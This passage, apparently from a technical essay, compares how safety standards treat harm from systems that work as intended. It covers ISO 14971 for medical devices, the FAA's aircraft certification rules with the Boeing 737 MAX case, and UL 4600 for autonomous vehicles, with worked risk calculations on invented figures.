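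The definitions would also be hard to audit. An assessor can check how many hours a car drove without an incident, but there is no unit for importance to stakeholders, and Koopman and Widen give no rule for deciding who is a stakeholder. Individual constraints are easier to check, often easier than an estimate of risk, because an assessor can observe whether a car stops at a stop sign. The main difficulty is telling whether the list of constraints is complete.

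A critic might therefore prefer to keep the existing terms and read them more widely. Koopman and Widen reply that companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation, and that a standard's meaning should be explicit. This is a good argument against relying on the wide reading of ISO 21448. A company that wants to save money will probably adopt the narrow reading, which lets it treat its deliberate trade-offs as correct specification and leave them out of the analysis.

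But the same incentive would affect the new definitions. A company could consult a few friendly stakeholders, write down a few easy constraints and meet them all. Legislators can make this harder by setting some of the constraints themselves. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as Nolte and colleagues describe it, treats driving safely and driving legally as separate requirements, and a vehicle drives legally only if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. A car programmed to roll through stop signs could fail that test even if nobody could show it was dangerous.

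## How does ISO 14971 treat medical devices that harm in normal use?

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, treats harm from a device that works properly as a risk like any other, and lets the manufacturer accept that risk if the expected benefit is large enough. A standard for medical devices could not assume, as ISO 26262 does, that the intended function is safe. A scalpel has to cut the patient, and a radiotherapy beam usually has to pass through healthy tissue to reach a tumour. A pump can deliver exactly the prescribed dose of a strong painkiller to someone who cannot tolerate it. If the standard counted only malfunctions as sources of hazards, manufacturers could leave these cases out of their analysis.

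IEC first planned separate standards for the basic safety and the performance of medical electrical equipment, as for household appliances, since a kettle can be safe even if it doesn't boil water. The introduction to *Medical electrical equipment* (2005), the general part of the IEC 60601 series, calls this separation "somewhat inappropriate" for medical devices. A device that delivers energy or drugs inaccurately can injure a patient, so its performance is part of its safety. ISO 26262, by contrast, leaves nominal performance out of its scope.

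### The 2019 definitions

The third edition of ISO 14971, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), remains current, since ISO confirmed it in March 2025. Its definitions of harm, hazard, hazardous situation and risk match those in Guide 51. Three more of its terms matter for harm in normal use:

| Term | Meaning in ISO 14971 |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The use that the manufacturer describes in its specifications, instructions and other information |
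| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | A use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable behaviour |
| Benefit | A positive effect of using the device on a person's health, on the management of patients or on public health |

None of these definitions mentions a fault or a departure from design intent. ISO added the definition of benefit in 2019.

### From hazard to harm

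In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, Van Vroonhoven, a Philips engineer who led the working group responsible for the standard, divides the risk analysis into four steps. The manufacturer first documents the intended use, then identifies the characteristics that affect safety, such as radiation, moving parts or measurement accuracy. Next it looks for hazards and for the sequences of events that could turn them into hazardous situations. It must do this for the device in its normal condition as well as with a defect or fault. Finally, it estimates the risk from each hazardous situation.

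The manufacturer can split the probability of harm, P, into two parts:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. The split is optional, but it makes the difference between normal use and a fault easy to see. The table applies it to a radiotherapy machine, with invented figures for one course of treatment:

| | Normal use | Fault |
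|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Radiation | Radiation |
| Sequence of events | The beam passes through the skin to reach the tumour | A control fails and the beam stays on too long |
| Hazardous situation | The skin receives the planned dose | The skin receives far more than the planned dose |
| Harm | Severe skin injury | Severe skin injury |
| P1 | About 1 | 0.0001 |
| P2 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| P1 × P2 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |
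| Injuries in 100,000 courses | 2,000 | 5 |

Adding the two gives the total probability of a severe skin injury:

0.02 + 0.00005 = 0.02005

That is 2,005 injuries in 100,000 courses. In normal use P1 is about 1 because the treatment itself exposes the patient to the hazard. A control that never failed would prevent five of the injuries. Designers would prevent 1,000 by sending the beam in from several directions, if the lower dose to each patch of skin halved P2 in normal use. An analysis that starts with malfunctions, as HARA does, would contain only the right-hand column.

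The fault may still deserve more attention than these figures suggest, because an overdose can also kill. If one overdosed patient in ten died, there would be one death in 100,000 courses. Van Vroonhoven advises manufacturers to estimate each kind of harm as a separate risk, not just the most severe. The formula gives no way to add one death to 2,005 skin injuries, a difficulty Ladkin illustrated with cycling. The figure for the fault could also be hard to obtain. If a software mistake caused the control to fail, the failure would be systematic, and engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of such failures.

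Analysts sometimes confuse the probability of a fault with P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs. A column in Outsourced Pharma (2021) calls the malfunction of a continuous glucose monitor, which measures a patient's blood sugar, "only a trigger event". The hazardous situation comes later, for instance when a patient relies on a wrong reading to decide how much insulin to take. If the monitor gives wrong readings on one day in 1,000 and the patient acts on them on only a tenth of those days, P1 is one in 10,000 per day. Someone who used the fault rate instead would overestimate the risk from the malfunction tenfold and would also miss hazardous situations that arise without a malfunction.

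### Reducing the risk, then weighing it

A manufacturer that judges a risk unacceptable must try to reduce it, following the order in Guide 51, first through safe design, then through protective measures such as lead screens and alarms, and finally through information for users. Safe design has limits in radiotherapy, because a beam too weak to damage skin might also be too weak to treat the tumour. The manufacturer must also check that its measures do not create new risks.

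Van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating how risky a device would be without a protective measure that is always part of its design. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 use such an estimate to set a SIL, but ISO 14971 has no equivalent of the SIL.

If the risk is still too high and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may carry out a benefit-risk analysis, using data and literature to determine whether the benefits of the intended use outweigh the residual risk. If they do not, the manufacturer can change the device or restrict its use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. Otherwise it has to stop developing the device.

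The manufacturer must then consider all the residual risks together, even if each is acceptable individually. Van Vroonhoven gives the example of one protective measure that controls two independent risks, so that losing it would expose people to both. The 2007 edition told manufacturers to compare the overall risk with their criteria first, and allowed them to consider benefits only if the risk did not meet those criteria. Since 2019 they have had to evaluate the overall risk in relation to the benefits from the start, using a method and criteria they set in advance. ISO 26262 has no explicit requirement of this kind.

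Under this procedure, a manufacturer can state that its device will injure some patients and still call it safe, because ISO 14971 defines safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk. The manufacturer doesn't have to find a mistake in the specification or describe the injuries as failures, but it must tell users about significant residual risks. Van Vroonhoven's examples are reddened skin after radiotherapy, blood in the urine after a machine breaks up kidney stones with shock waves, and a swollen eye after eye surgery.

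This disclosure matters because the manufacturer weighs benefit and risk only for the intended patients as a group. ISO 14971 does not cover the decision to use a device in a particular procedure, since that may depend on the individual patient's health and opinions. For example, a patient with unusually sensitive skin might reasonably refuse a treatment that is worthwhile for most people.

Acceptance is also provisional. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer has to collect information about it and about alternative treatments. If the benefit turns out smaller than expected, or a new technology achieves the same result with less risk, the manufacturer must investigate whether the benefit still outweighs the risk, so a device could lose its justification even if it has not become more dangerous.

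### Normal condition and single fault condition

IEC 60601-1, the electrical safety standard, also covers devices with and without faults, but it uses "normal" in a narrower sense. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), which combines the 2005 text with two later amendments, defines normal condition as one in which "all means provided for protection against hazards are intact". In a single fault condition, one means of reducing a risk is defective or one abnormal condition is present.

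Suppose an X-ray tube hangs above a patient on a cable, with a separate catch to hold it if the cable breaks. In normal condition, both are intact. If the cable breaks, the machine is in a single fault condition and the catch must hold the tube. The design is "single fault safe" if someone will notice the broken cable before the catch also fails, or if the catch has a negligible chance of failing during the machine's service life. The designers could also omit the catch and use a cable so strong that it is very unlikely to break. IEC gives the example of a part that can bear eight times its maximum load.

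Engineers usually have to consider only one fault at a time, but IEC counts faults that are very likely, unpredictable or undetectable as part of the normal condition. If nobody could tell that the catch had broken, engineers would have to assume it was broken and then consider what happens when the cable snaps. So "normal" in this standard can include something that an ordinary user would call broken.

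The same distinction applies to electric current. 601help's *Ask the Expert* explains that even a very low voltage can drive a fatal current through internal tissue, for instance where a device enters the body through a break in the skin. The standard therefore limits how much current may leak from a device in both conditions.

With two exceptions, IEC's specific requirements do not cover hazards "inherent in the intended physiological function" of the equipment, such as those from current or radiation that the device is *meant* to deliver. A radiotherapy machine that burns skin in normal use could therefore pass every electrical test. However, IEC also requires manufacturers to carry out a risk management process that complies with ISO 14971, and they have to assess the burns as part of that process.

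### What machine learning adds

A machine learning program can pass its tests and still give wrong answers for some patients, so the ISO 14971 definitions fit it better than a definition based on malfunction. In 2023, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, and BSI jointly published guidance on medical devices that use machine learning. It is called AAMI TIR34971 in the United States and BS/AAMI 34971 in Britain. The guidance was developed from a 2022 report that the US Food and Drug Administration had recognized, according to AAMI (2023). BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* says that the two bodies always hoped the guidance would become the basis for international guidance.

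That guidance came out in June 2026 as ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), also called ISO/TS 24971-2. The final draft, ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), credits the AAMI report with "valuable input" and adds no requirements to ISO 14971. A TechNation article similarly describes the AAMI guidance as applying the same process to "new ways to fail".

Between them, the documents name several sources of risk that need no broken part. The examples here are invented:

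| Source of risk | How it could lead to harm |
|---|---|
| Training data | The data include few children, so the program misreads children's scans |
| Overtrust | A doctor stops checking a program that is usually right, and misses the case where it is wrong |
| Poor explainability | A doctor cannot see that the program based its advice on an irrelevant detail |
| Autonomy | The program selects and starts a treatment before anyone can object |
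| Model drift | A hospital changes its scanners, and the program gradually becomes less accurate |
| Continuous learning | The program changes in use, so earlier tests no longer describe it |

Overtrust is unusual because good performance can cause it. A doctor may stop checking a program that has been right a thousand times.

The AAMI guidance also covers bias and health inequity, according to GlobalSpec's *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023). ISO's draft defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats some objects, people or groups compared with others. Suppose a program has to detect at least 90% of skin cancers. Its makers test it on 900 patients with light skin and 100 with dark skin, all of whom have cancer:

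| Patients | Cancers | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Dark skin | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

The program meets its target exactly, yet it misses 5% of the cancers in one group and 55% in the other. ISO's draft warns that the acceptance criteria for such a device are different from the criteria for acceptable risk. Meeting the target therefore does not show that the risk is acceptable. The draft also tells developers to set the acceptance criteria before they see any test results, which makes it harder to choose a target the program already meets.

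Whether bias is itself a hazard is debatable. ISO 14971 includes incorrect information among its examples of hazards, but Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, objects that information cannot hurt anyone directly and reports that many companies use a narrower definition. Under that definition, the hazard in the skin cancer example would be the untreated cancer, and the wrong result would be one step in the sequence of events. The choice of definition matters little if the manufacturer traces the whole sequence, but a company that lists only direct physical hazards could miss the bias.

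### What the weighing depends on

Manufacturers can weigh benefit against risk only if they know what the device is for. A statement of intended use typically covers the medical condition, the patients, the users and the setting, each of which affects the estimates of benefit and risk. General-purpose AI models have no single stated use, which is a serious obstacle to making these estimates. The new ISO guidance does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI.

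A device's benefits also need evidence. Data on similar devices can help, but few devices closely resemble a truly new one. Manufacturers set the policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. ISO 14971 requires objective criteria but doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk, so a company with a financial interest in the decision has some freedom to choose the criteria. That freedom is limited because the company must take regulations, other standards and stakeholders' known concerns into account.

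Weighing risk against benefit is most persuasive when the same person faces the risk and gets the benefit. A radiotherapy patient may get a skin injury but may also be cured. A radiographer who works near the machine faces some risk from stray radiation but gets no treatment. ISO 14971 counts harm to users and other people, but its definition of benefit includes benefits to public health and does not require the person who benefits to be the one at risk. A large benefit to patients could therefore outweigh an injury to a bystander.

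European law has treated this question similarly. The older directive, in *Annex I Essential Requirements*, protected patients, users and other people, but weighed the risks against "the benefits to the patient". The current regulation, as reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, weighs risks and undesirable side-effects against benefits to "the patient and/or user". Neither passage requires that people who gain nothing face less risk than people who benefit. But the directive also required risks to be compatible with a high level of protection of health and safety, which could protect a bystander however much the patient gained.

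The introduction to ISO 14971 says that people judge a risk differently if exposure seems involuntary or falls on a vulnerable group. It presents this as a fact about risk perception and sets no limit based on it. Some local rules are stricter. Van Vroonhoven cites the principle that the radiation dose to *any* person must be as low as reasonably achievable. Under that principle, a manufacturer could not leave out a lead screen on the grounds that patients gain far more than radiographers lose. But the principle requires only reasonable reductions, so it does not settle whether the remaining dose to the radiographer is fair.

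Emergency braking raises the same problem as the radiographer's exposure, since the passenger's neck is injured to save the child. A car maker that borrowed the medical method would at least have to estimate both outcomes and record why it accepted the injury. It could not justify the injury by a benefit to the passenger from that stop, though it might argue that passengers benefit from such systems when they are pedestrians themselves.

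Benefits and harms can also fall on different patients. The skin cancer program might save many lives overall while falsely reassuring people with dark skin, some of whom would otherwise have seen a specialist. The manufacturer could restrict the program's intended use to patients with light skin. That would prevent the false reassurance, but patients with dark skin would get no benefit from the program until someone improved it.

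## How does aircraft certification separate intended function from failure?

Aircraft certification has one set of rules to ensure that equipment does its job and another to limit how often dangerous failures occur, whereas ISO 14971 covers normal use and faults in the same analysis. The aircraft rules cover more than ISO 26262, which leaves out nominal performance. But they do not clearly cover injuries caused by equipment that works as intended and has no mistakes in its requirements.

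### The rules on intended function

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies large passenger aircraft under Part 25 of its regulations, which it revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Section 25.1301 requires each item of equipment to be "of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function". Section 25.1309(a) adds that equipment must "perform as intended under the airplane operating and environmental conditions" if the regulations require the equipment or if its improper functioning would reduce safety.

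*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on how to comply, explains that these conditions include the whole normal range in the flight manual and the weather an aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet. Manufacturers can use tests, analysis or experience with comparable equipment as evidence.

Equipment for passengers' convenience, such as entertainment screens, does not have to work, but it must not endanger the aircraft or the people in it, whether it is "functioning normally or abnormally". This wording explicitly covers harm from equipment that works properly, but it applies only to the equipment that matters least to safe flight. For more important equipment, the guidance is that manufacturers should confirm that its normal functioning does not disturb other important equipment.

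The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the European rules as CS-25, with the same structure and numbering as the American ones. A manufacturer that wants approval in both the United States and Europe has to satisfy both versions. The American rule refers to normal and abnormal functioning, while the European one requires that convenience equipment not be a source of danger in itself. The FAA considers the two phrases to mean much the same.

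### What counts as a failure condition

Section 25.1309(b) limits how often "failure conditions" may occur. The FAA defines a failure condition as a condition "caused or contributed to by one or more failures or errors" that affects the aircraft, its occupants or other people. The definition includes the phase of flight, the weather and external events such as bird strikes as factors, but none of these can create a failure condition without a failure or an error.

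A failure is an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended". An error is an omission or wrong action by the crew or mechanics, or a mistake in development, including a mistake in the requirements. Errors can cause failures but do not count as failures. A mistake in the specification is enough to create a failure condition, so aircraft engineers do not have to decide whether a system with a faulty specification has "failed".

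Harm that involves no mistake is harder to classify. Suppose an autopilot climbs sharply to avoid another aircraft, as its designers intended, and a flight attendant falls and breaks an arm. If the climb was no sharper than necessary, there is no failure or error, so no probability limit applies. The equipment performed as intended, so it satisfies section 25.1309(a). The engineers might still notice the danger, because under the guidance they should consider normal responses to unusual external events when they look for failure conditions, but it would not fit the definition of a failure condition.

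### From minor to catastrophic

The permitted probability of a failure condition falls as its effects get worse:

| Class | Typical effects | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
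| Hazardous | Crew too busy to be relied on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The figure for minor conditions is only a reference value, and manufacturers do not have to calculate it. A catastrophic condition must also not result from any single failure, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA counts two deaths as "multiple", so the hazardous class seems to allow only one. Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic, but the FAA declined, partly to stay in line with EASA.

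The limit of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, according to the FAA, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde to do better than the resulting rate of one in ten million. Checking the total for every possible hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

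10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The figure is therefore based on a rough estimate and a convenient assumption. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed to meet it, and to meet the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, have had an acceptable safety record.

### A system with two channels

Suppose two channels control an aircraft's rudder, and losing both would be catastrophic. Each channel fails at random once in 100,000 hours, an average flight lasts 2.5 hours, and a check before each flight confirms that both channels work. The probability that a given channel fails during a flight is

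10⁻⁵ × 2.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail during the same flight is the square of this, or 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, a quarter of the limit.

Now suppose the second channel is a backup that can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours. By the end of that interval, there is a probability of about 0.01 that it has already failed. The aircraft could then lose both channels at a rate of

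10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is a hundred times the limit. To get back to 10⁻⁹, the mechanics would have to test the backup every ten hours, or about every four flights.

The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, but they may fail together if both run software written from the same mistaken requirement. The FAA therefore treats failures with a common cause as a single failure. It also does not expect anyone to calculate the probability of a requirements mistake. For complex systems, manufacturers use "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. IEC 61508 deals with systematic failures in much the same way.

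This process has to be more thorough when the effects of the system malfunctioning or stopping would be more severe. If losing a function would be a nuisance, the function and its requirements get less scrutiny. This is a weakness if the function can do more harm by working than by stopping.

### The 2024 revision and the industry guides

The revised American rules took effect on 26 September 2024. Much of the change concerns hidden failures like that of the untested backup. If two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must now show that further protection is impractical. It must also show that the remaining risk once the hidden failure has occurred is no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour, and that the hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

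In one of the FAA's examples, an active failure with a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight combines with a hidden failure with a probability of 4 in 1,000. The product of the two probabilities is 10⁻⁹, but the design does not comply because the hidden failure alone is too likely. The rule thus prevents a manufacturer from relying on one very reliable part when its backup may have failed weeks earlier.

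The revision also relaxed the rules on intended function, so equipment that is not needed for safe flight no longer has to "function properly when installed". EASA had adopted most of the new provisions on hidden failures in January 2020, and the FAA changed its proposal to match them more closely after almost every organisation that commented requested this.

Manufacturers use two guides from SAE International for detailed methods. ARP4754 describes how to develop an aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761 describes how to assess their safety. SAE published the current versions, ARP4754B and ARP4761A, in December 2023. The FAA accepts the methods in both as valid when engineers apply them correctly. Putze and colleagues, writing about the previous versions, say that civil aerospace procedures address both functional safety and topics comparable to those in ISO 21448. That is a fair description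 for mistaken requirements, because under ARP4754, engineers check that the requirements are complete and correct as well as that the design meets them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a function called the manoeuvring characteristics augmentation system (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

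Boeing had added MCAS to give the new model the right control feel, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. When the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the nose and the oncoming air. In both accidents the sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS responded as it would have to a true one.

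Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS command in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. Under that classification, a single failure was allowed to cause the command if this happened no more than about once in 100,000 hours. If Boeing had classified it as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited the design, however reliable the sensor was.

The classification depended on what pilots would do. According to *Flying*, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an MCAS malfunction as runaway trim, a familiar problem with a known remedy, and so left MCAS out of their training. The NTSB, which took part in both investigations, examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) and found that the pilots' responses did not match what Boeing's hazard assessments had assumed. The false reading had set off several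 other alerts at the same time. *Aerospace America* reported that this combination did not prompt the pilots to carry out the correct procedure immediately, and that Boeing had not tested how crews would respond to all the alerts together.

An example with invented figures shows how much the assumption mattered. Suppose the sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. The design just meets the limit for a major condition if every crew recovers, but if one crew in a hundred does not, aircraft are lost at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic condition. The safety analysis cannot include such a failure rate for crews, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. Instead, the analysis may assume the crew responds successfully if the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive.

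An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), studied how the FAA had approved the system. The FAA set up the panel in June 2019 with members from its own staff, NASA and foreign regulators, according to the cover letter of the panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). AVweb reported the panel's finding that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification. The FAA knew too little about what MCAS did and had only limited involvement in oversight, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Insurance Journal added that the FAA had assigned too few specialists, and that the panel found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees authorized to approve design changes on the FAA's behalf.

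### Which rule should have caught it?

The failure rule should have prevented the design, since a false sensor reading is an ordinary failure and the outcome was catastrophic. The rule covered the danger, but Boeing applied it with a mistaken belief about pilots. The MAX is therefore not a clear case of harm from correct performance, even though the MCAS software did what its designers had specified.

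The intended function rules were also relevant. The FAA (2022) listed three safety issues with MCAS: its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands after resetting itself, and how far it could move the tail. The last two concern what Boeing had designed the function to do. An engineer who asked whether MCAS was "appropriate to its intended function" could have questioned why a system for adjusting control feel needed so much power over the aircraft. But the rule does not limit that power, and MCAS might well have passed with a correct sensor reading.

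This makes the panel's finding about the complete function important, because the danger became clear only from the combination of the false sensor reading, the repeated commands and the pilots' workload. Someone who studied the parts separately would have seen a sensor that rarely gave a false reading and software that followed its requirements.

AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between what Boeing and the FAA had assumed during certification and what the crews faced. The NTSB recommended that safety assessments take account of all the alerts a crew might face at once. Congress passed a law in 2020 that led the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers should consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at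 all, and crew action should not replace appropriate design. Manufacturers may still count on pilots to deal with a failure if this takes no exceptional skill or strength, so the classification can still depend on a prediction of how pilots will behave.

### Fowler's complaint about aviation and rail

Derek Fowler's objection is more fundamental, because it would apply even if engineers classified every failure correctly. In research published in 2015, he examined representative safety standards in rail and aviation, including air traffic management. He later summarized his finding that some of these standards were "wholly inadequate" because they dealt far more with the reliability of safety systems than with how much those systems reduce risk.

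Like the water valve in the chemical plant, a system that puts out fires in an aircraft's cargo hold can work every time and still do too little. The FAA lets manufacturers assume that such fires start at a rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. Suppose that any fire the suppression system does not control will destroy the aircraft. To keep losses to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the system may fail on at most

10⁻⁹ ÷ (3.5 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.03

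or about 3% of fires. Now suppose that the system never fails, but that its gas is too weak for 10% of fires. Aircraft are then lost at 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, three and a half times the limit. An analysis that counted only failures would give the system a perfect score.

Defenders of the aircraft rules can reply that other requirements deal with this. Equipment must perform as intended in real operating conditions, so a fire suppression system that cannot control the fires it is meant for does not comply. Part 25 also has separate requirements for performance, handling and structural strength, and manufacturers carry out flight tests. Some requirements set explicit performance limits, such as the rule that a single failure in the brakes may at most double the stopping distance.

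The FAA gave a similar answer when Canada's regulator commented on the 2024 revision. The regulator pointed out that designers often have to balance ensuring that a system works when needed against preventing it from acting when it should not, and asked for more emphasis on the first. Thrust reversers present this conflict, as the accident at Warsaw showed. The FAA agreed that availability matters but said that existing rules, including section 25.1309(a)(1), already covered it.

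This reply is convincing where a regulator has set a measurable standard, as with brakes. It is weaker for new functions, such as the suppression system and MCAS, because "as intended" accepts whatever the manufacturer intended. If the manufacturer had intended the suppression system to control only 90% of fires, somebody would still have to judge whether that was enough, and section 25.1309(a) sets no figure.

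The reply also doesn't answer Fowler's complaint about air traffic management, since Part 25 applies to aircraft and not to the ground systems that keep them apart. Fowler notes that chance prevents many accidents in the air, because aircraft can miss each other in three dimensions. A poor safety system could therefore have a good record for a long time.

### Machine learning

SAE and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are jointly preparing a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). The plan keeps the division between function and failure at the aircraft level, where engineers would still identify and classify failure conditions with the existing guides. The new material covers the development of the machine-learning part, including the conditions in which it is meant to work and the data developers use to train and test it, so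 most of the additions strengthen the intended function side.

A trained model fits the existing definitions awkwardly. Suppose a model finds the runway in camera images during landing and gets it wrong once in 10,000 landings. Nothing has stopped working, so a wrong answer is not obviously a failure. If the developers measured this rate and accepted it, it is not obviously an error in the requirements either. Engineers could decide that the model's intended function is to find the runway every time, and treat each wrong answer as a failure. If an undetected wrong answer would be catastrophic, an independent monitor would then have to catch all but one in 100,000 of them:

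10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per landing

As with the two rudder channels, this holds only if the monitor's errors are independent of the model's. Fog that hides the runway from the model's camera could easily hide it from a second camera too.

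## What does UL 4600 ask of autonomous products instead?

UL 4600 requires the maker of an autonomous vehicle to present a safety case, and it does not limit which causes of danger the case must cover. Engineers can therefore include harm from a trained model's wrong answers without first deciding, as they would in aviation, whether a wrong answer is a failure or an error.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American non-profit standards body, developed UL 4600 with the company Edge Case Research and published it in April 2020. A panel of 31 experts voted on it, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added coverage of self-driving lorries, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains.

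*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, a 2020 paper from the robotaxi company, describes UL 4600 as goal-based and technology-agnostic. A goal-based standard sets out what a maker has to show and leaves the method open, whereas ISO 26262 has a set procedure for finding and rating hazards. The first edition of UL 4600 required makers to keep a hazard log but accepted any reasonable way of compiling it. "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it," Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division and a member of the panel, told Mobility Engineering.

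The standard is voluntary and developers do not have to publish their safety cases, so it is hard to tell how many follow it. Engineers at Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD have at least studied how to apply part of it (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*).

### Definitions without a cause

Koopman and Widen summarize the main definitions, which UL reconciled with those in other safety standards:

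| Term | Meaning in UL 4600 |
|---|---|
| Loss | A substantial bad outcome, such as damage to property or the environment, or the injury or death of an animal or a person |
| Risk | The probability of a loss event combined with its severity |
| Safe | Having an acceptable risk for the whole item, after mitigation, as the safety case defines it |
| Acceptable | Good enough to achieve the overall risk that the safety case sets for the item |
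| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a convincing, understandable and valid case that a system is safe for a stated use and environment |

None of these definitions mentions malfunction, design intent or insufficiency. If a car correctly brakes hard for a child and the car behind hits it, a passenger's neck injury is a loss. The damage to the two cars would be a loss even if nobody were hurt. Unfair treatment is less clearly included, and the replacement definitions Koopman and Widen proposed go further towards including it.

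The "item" can also include more than the vehicle. UL uses the word because safety may depend on infrastructure, services and support processes that people don't normally consider part of a car. If a robotaxi needs a mobile phone network to reach its remote staff, the maker has to consider what happens when the network is overloaded.

### How hazards enter the safety case

Chapters 5 to 17, the core of the standard, set out the content of the safety case in numbered clauses. Each clause is a requirement followed by a list of "prompt elements", or topics to address. Ratiu and colleagues list five classes of prompt: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended, and pitfall.

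UL 4600's prompts and clauses cover far more than driving, including sensing, machine learning, the company's safety culture and the effects of software updates. They also cover maintenance work, pedestrians and other people not operating the vehicle, physical damage to sensors, and reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse. ISO 21448, by contrast, leaves out deliberate abuse.

Prompts are useful partly because someone outside the project wrote them, so they can expose something that both a team's specification and its tests omit. UL says the lists are not exhaustive and expects design teams to add to them. It describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

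UL 4600 doesn't cover a human driver's vigilance or ability to take over, because it assumes that nobody supervises the driving. The overreliance on Autopilot that the NTSB found at Williston would therefore be outside its scope. The standard also leaves most details of information security to other standards.

One highly recommended prompt, unlike anything explicit in ISO 26262, is to add up the risk of the whole item. Suppose a maker identifies 200 independent hazards and reduces each to one death in 100 million hours of driving. Each may look tolerable, but the total is

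200 × 10⁻⁸ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour

or one death in 500,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove for 3,000 hours a year would kill about six people annually. The sum is simple if it covers only deaths. Because UL 4600 also counts damaged property and injured animals as losses, a maker who wants a single total has to decide how many dented doors are as bad as a broken leg. The prompt is not mandatory, so a maker could also leave the sum out.

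### A pedestrian at a junction

The T-junction case from Fu and colleagues, in which the software tracked a pedestrian but did not predict the crossing, shows how a hazard with no fault behind it could pass through the argument. The claims and figures below are invented, and they apply to right turns made near a pedestrian:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian in at most one turn in 10 million | The three claims below, taken together |
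| It detects and tracks pedestrians near the junction | Rates of missed pedestrians and false detections |
| It wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will not cross in at most one turn in 10,000 | Recorded and simulated crossings |
| After a wrong prediction, emergency braking prevents all but one collision in 1,000 | Track tests with dummies |

According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used the version of the standard that the panel voted on, the maker has to support the claim about perception with at least the rates of missed objects and of "ghost" objects that do not exist. The software at the T-junction could have done well on both, since it detected the pedestrian. A safety case that covered only perception would have missed the danger, so the maker also needs a claim about prediction.

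The last two claims support the top one through a multiplication:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ collisions per turn

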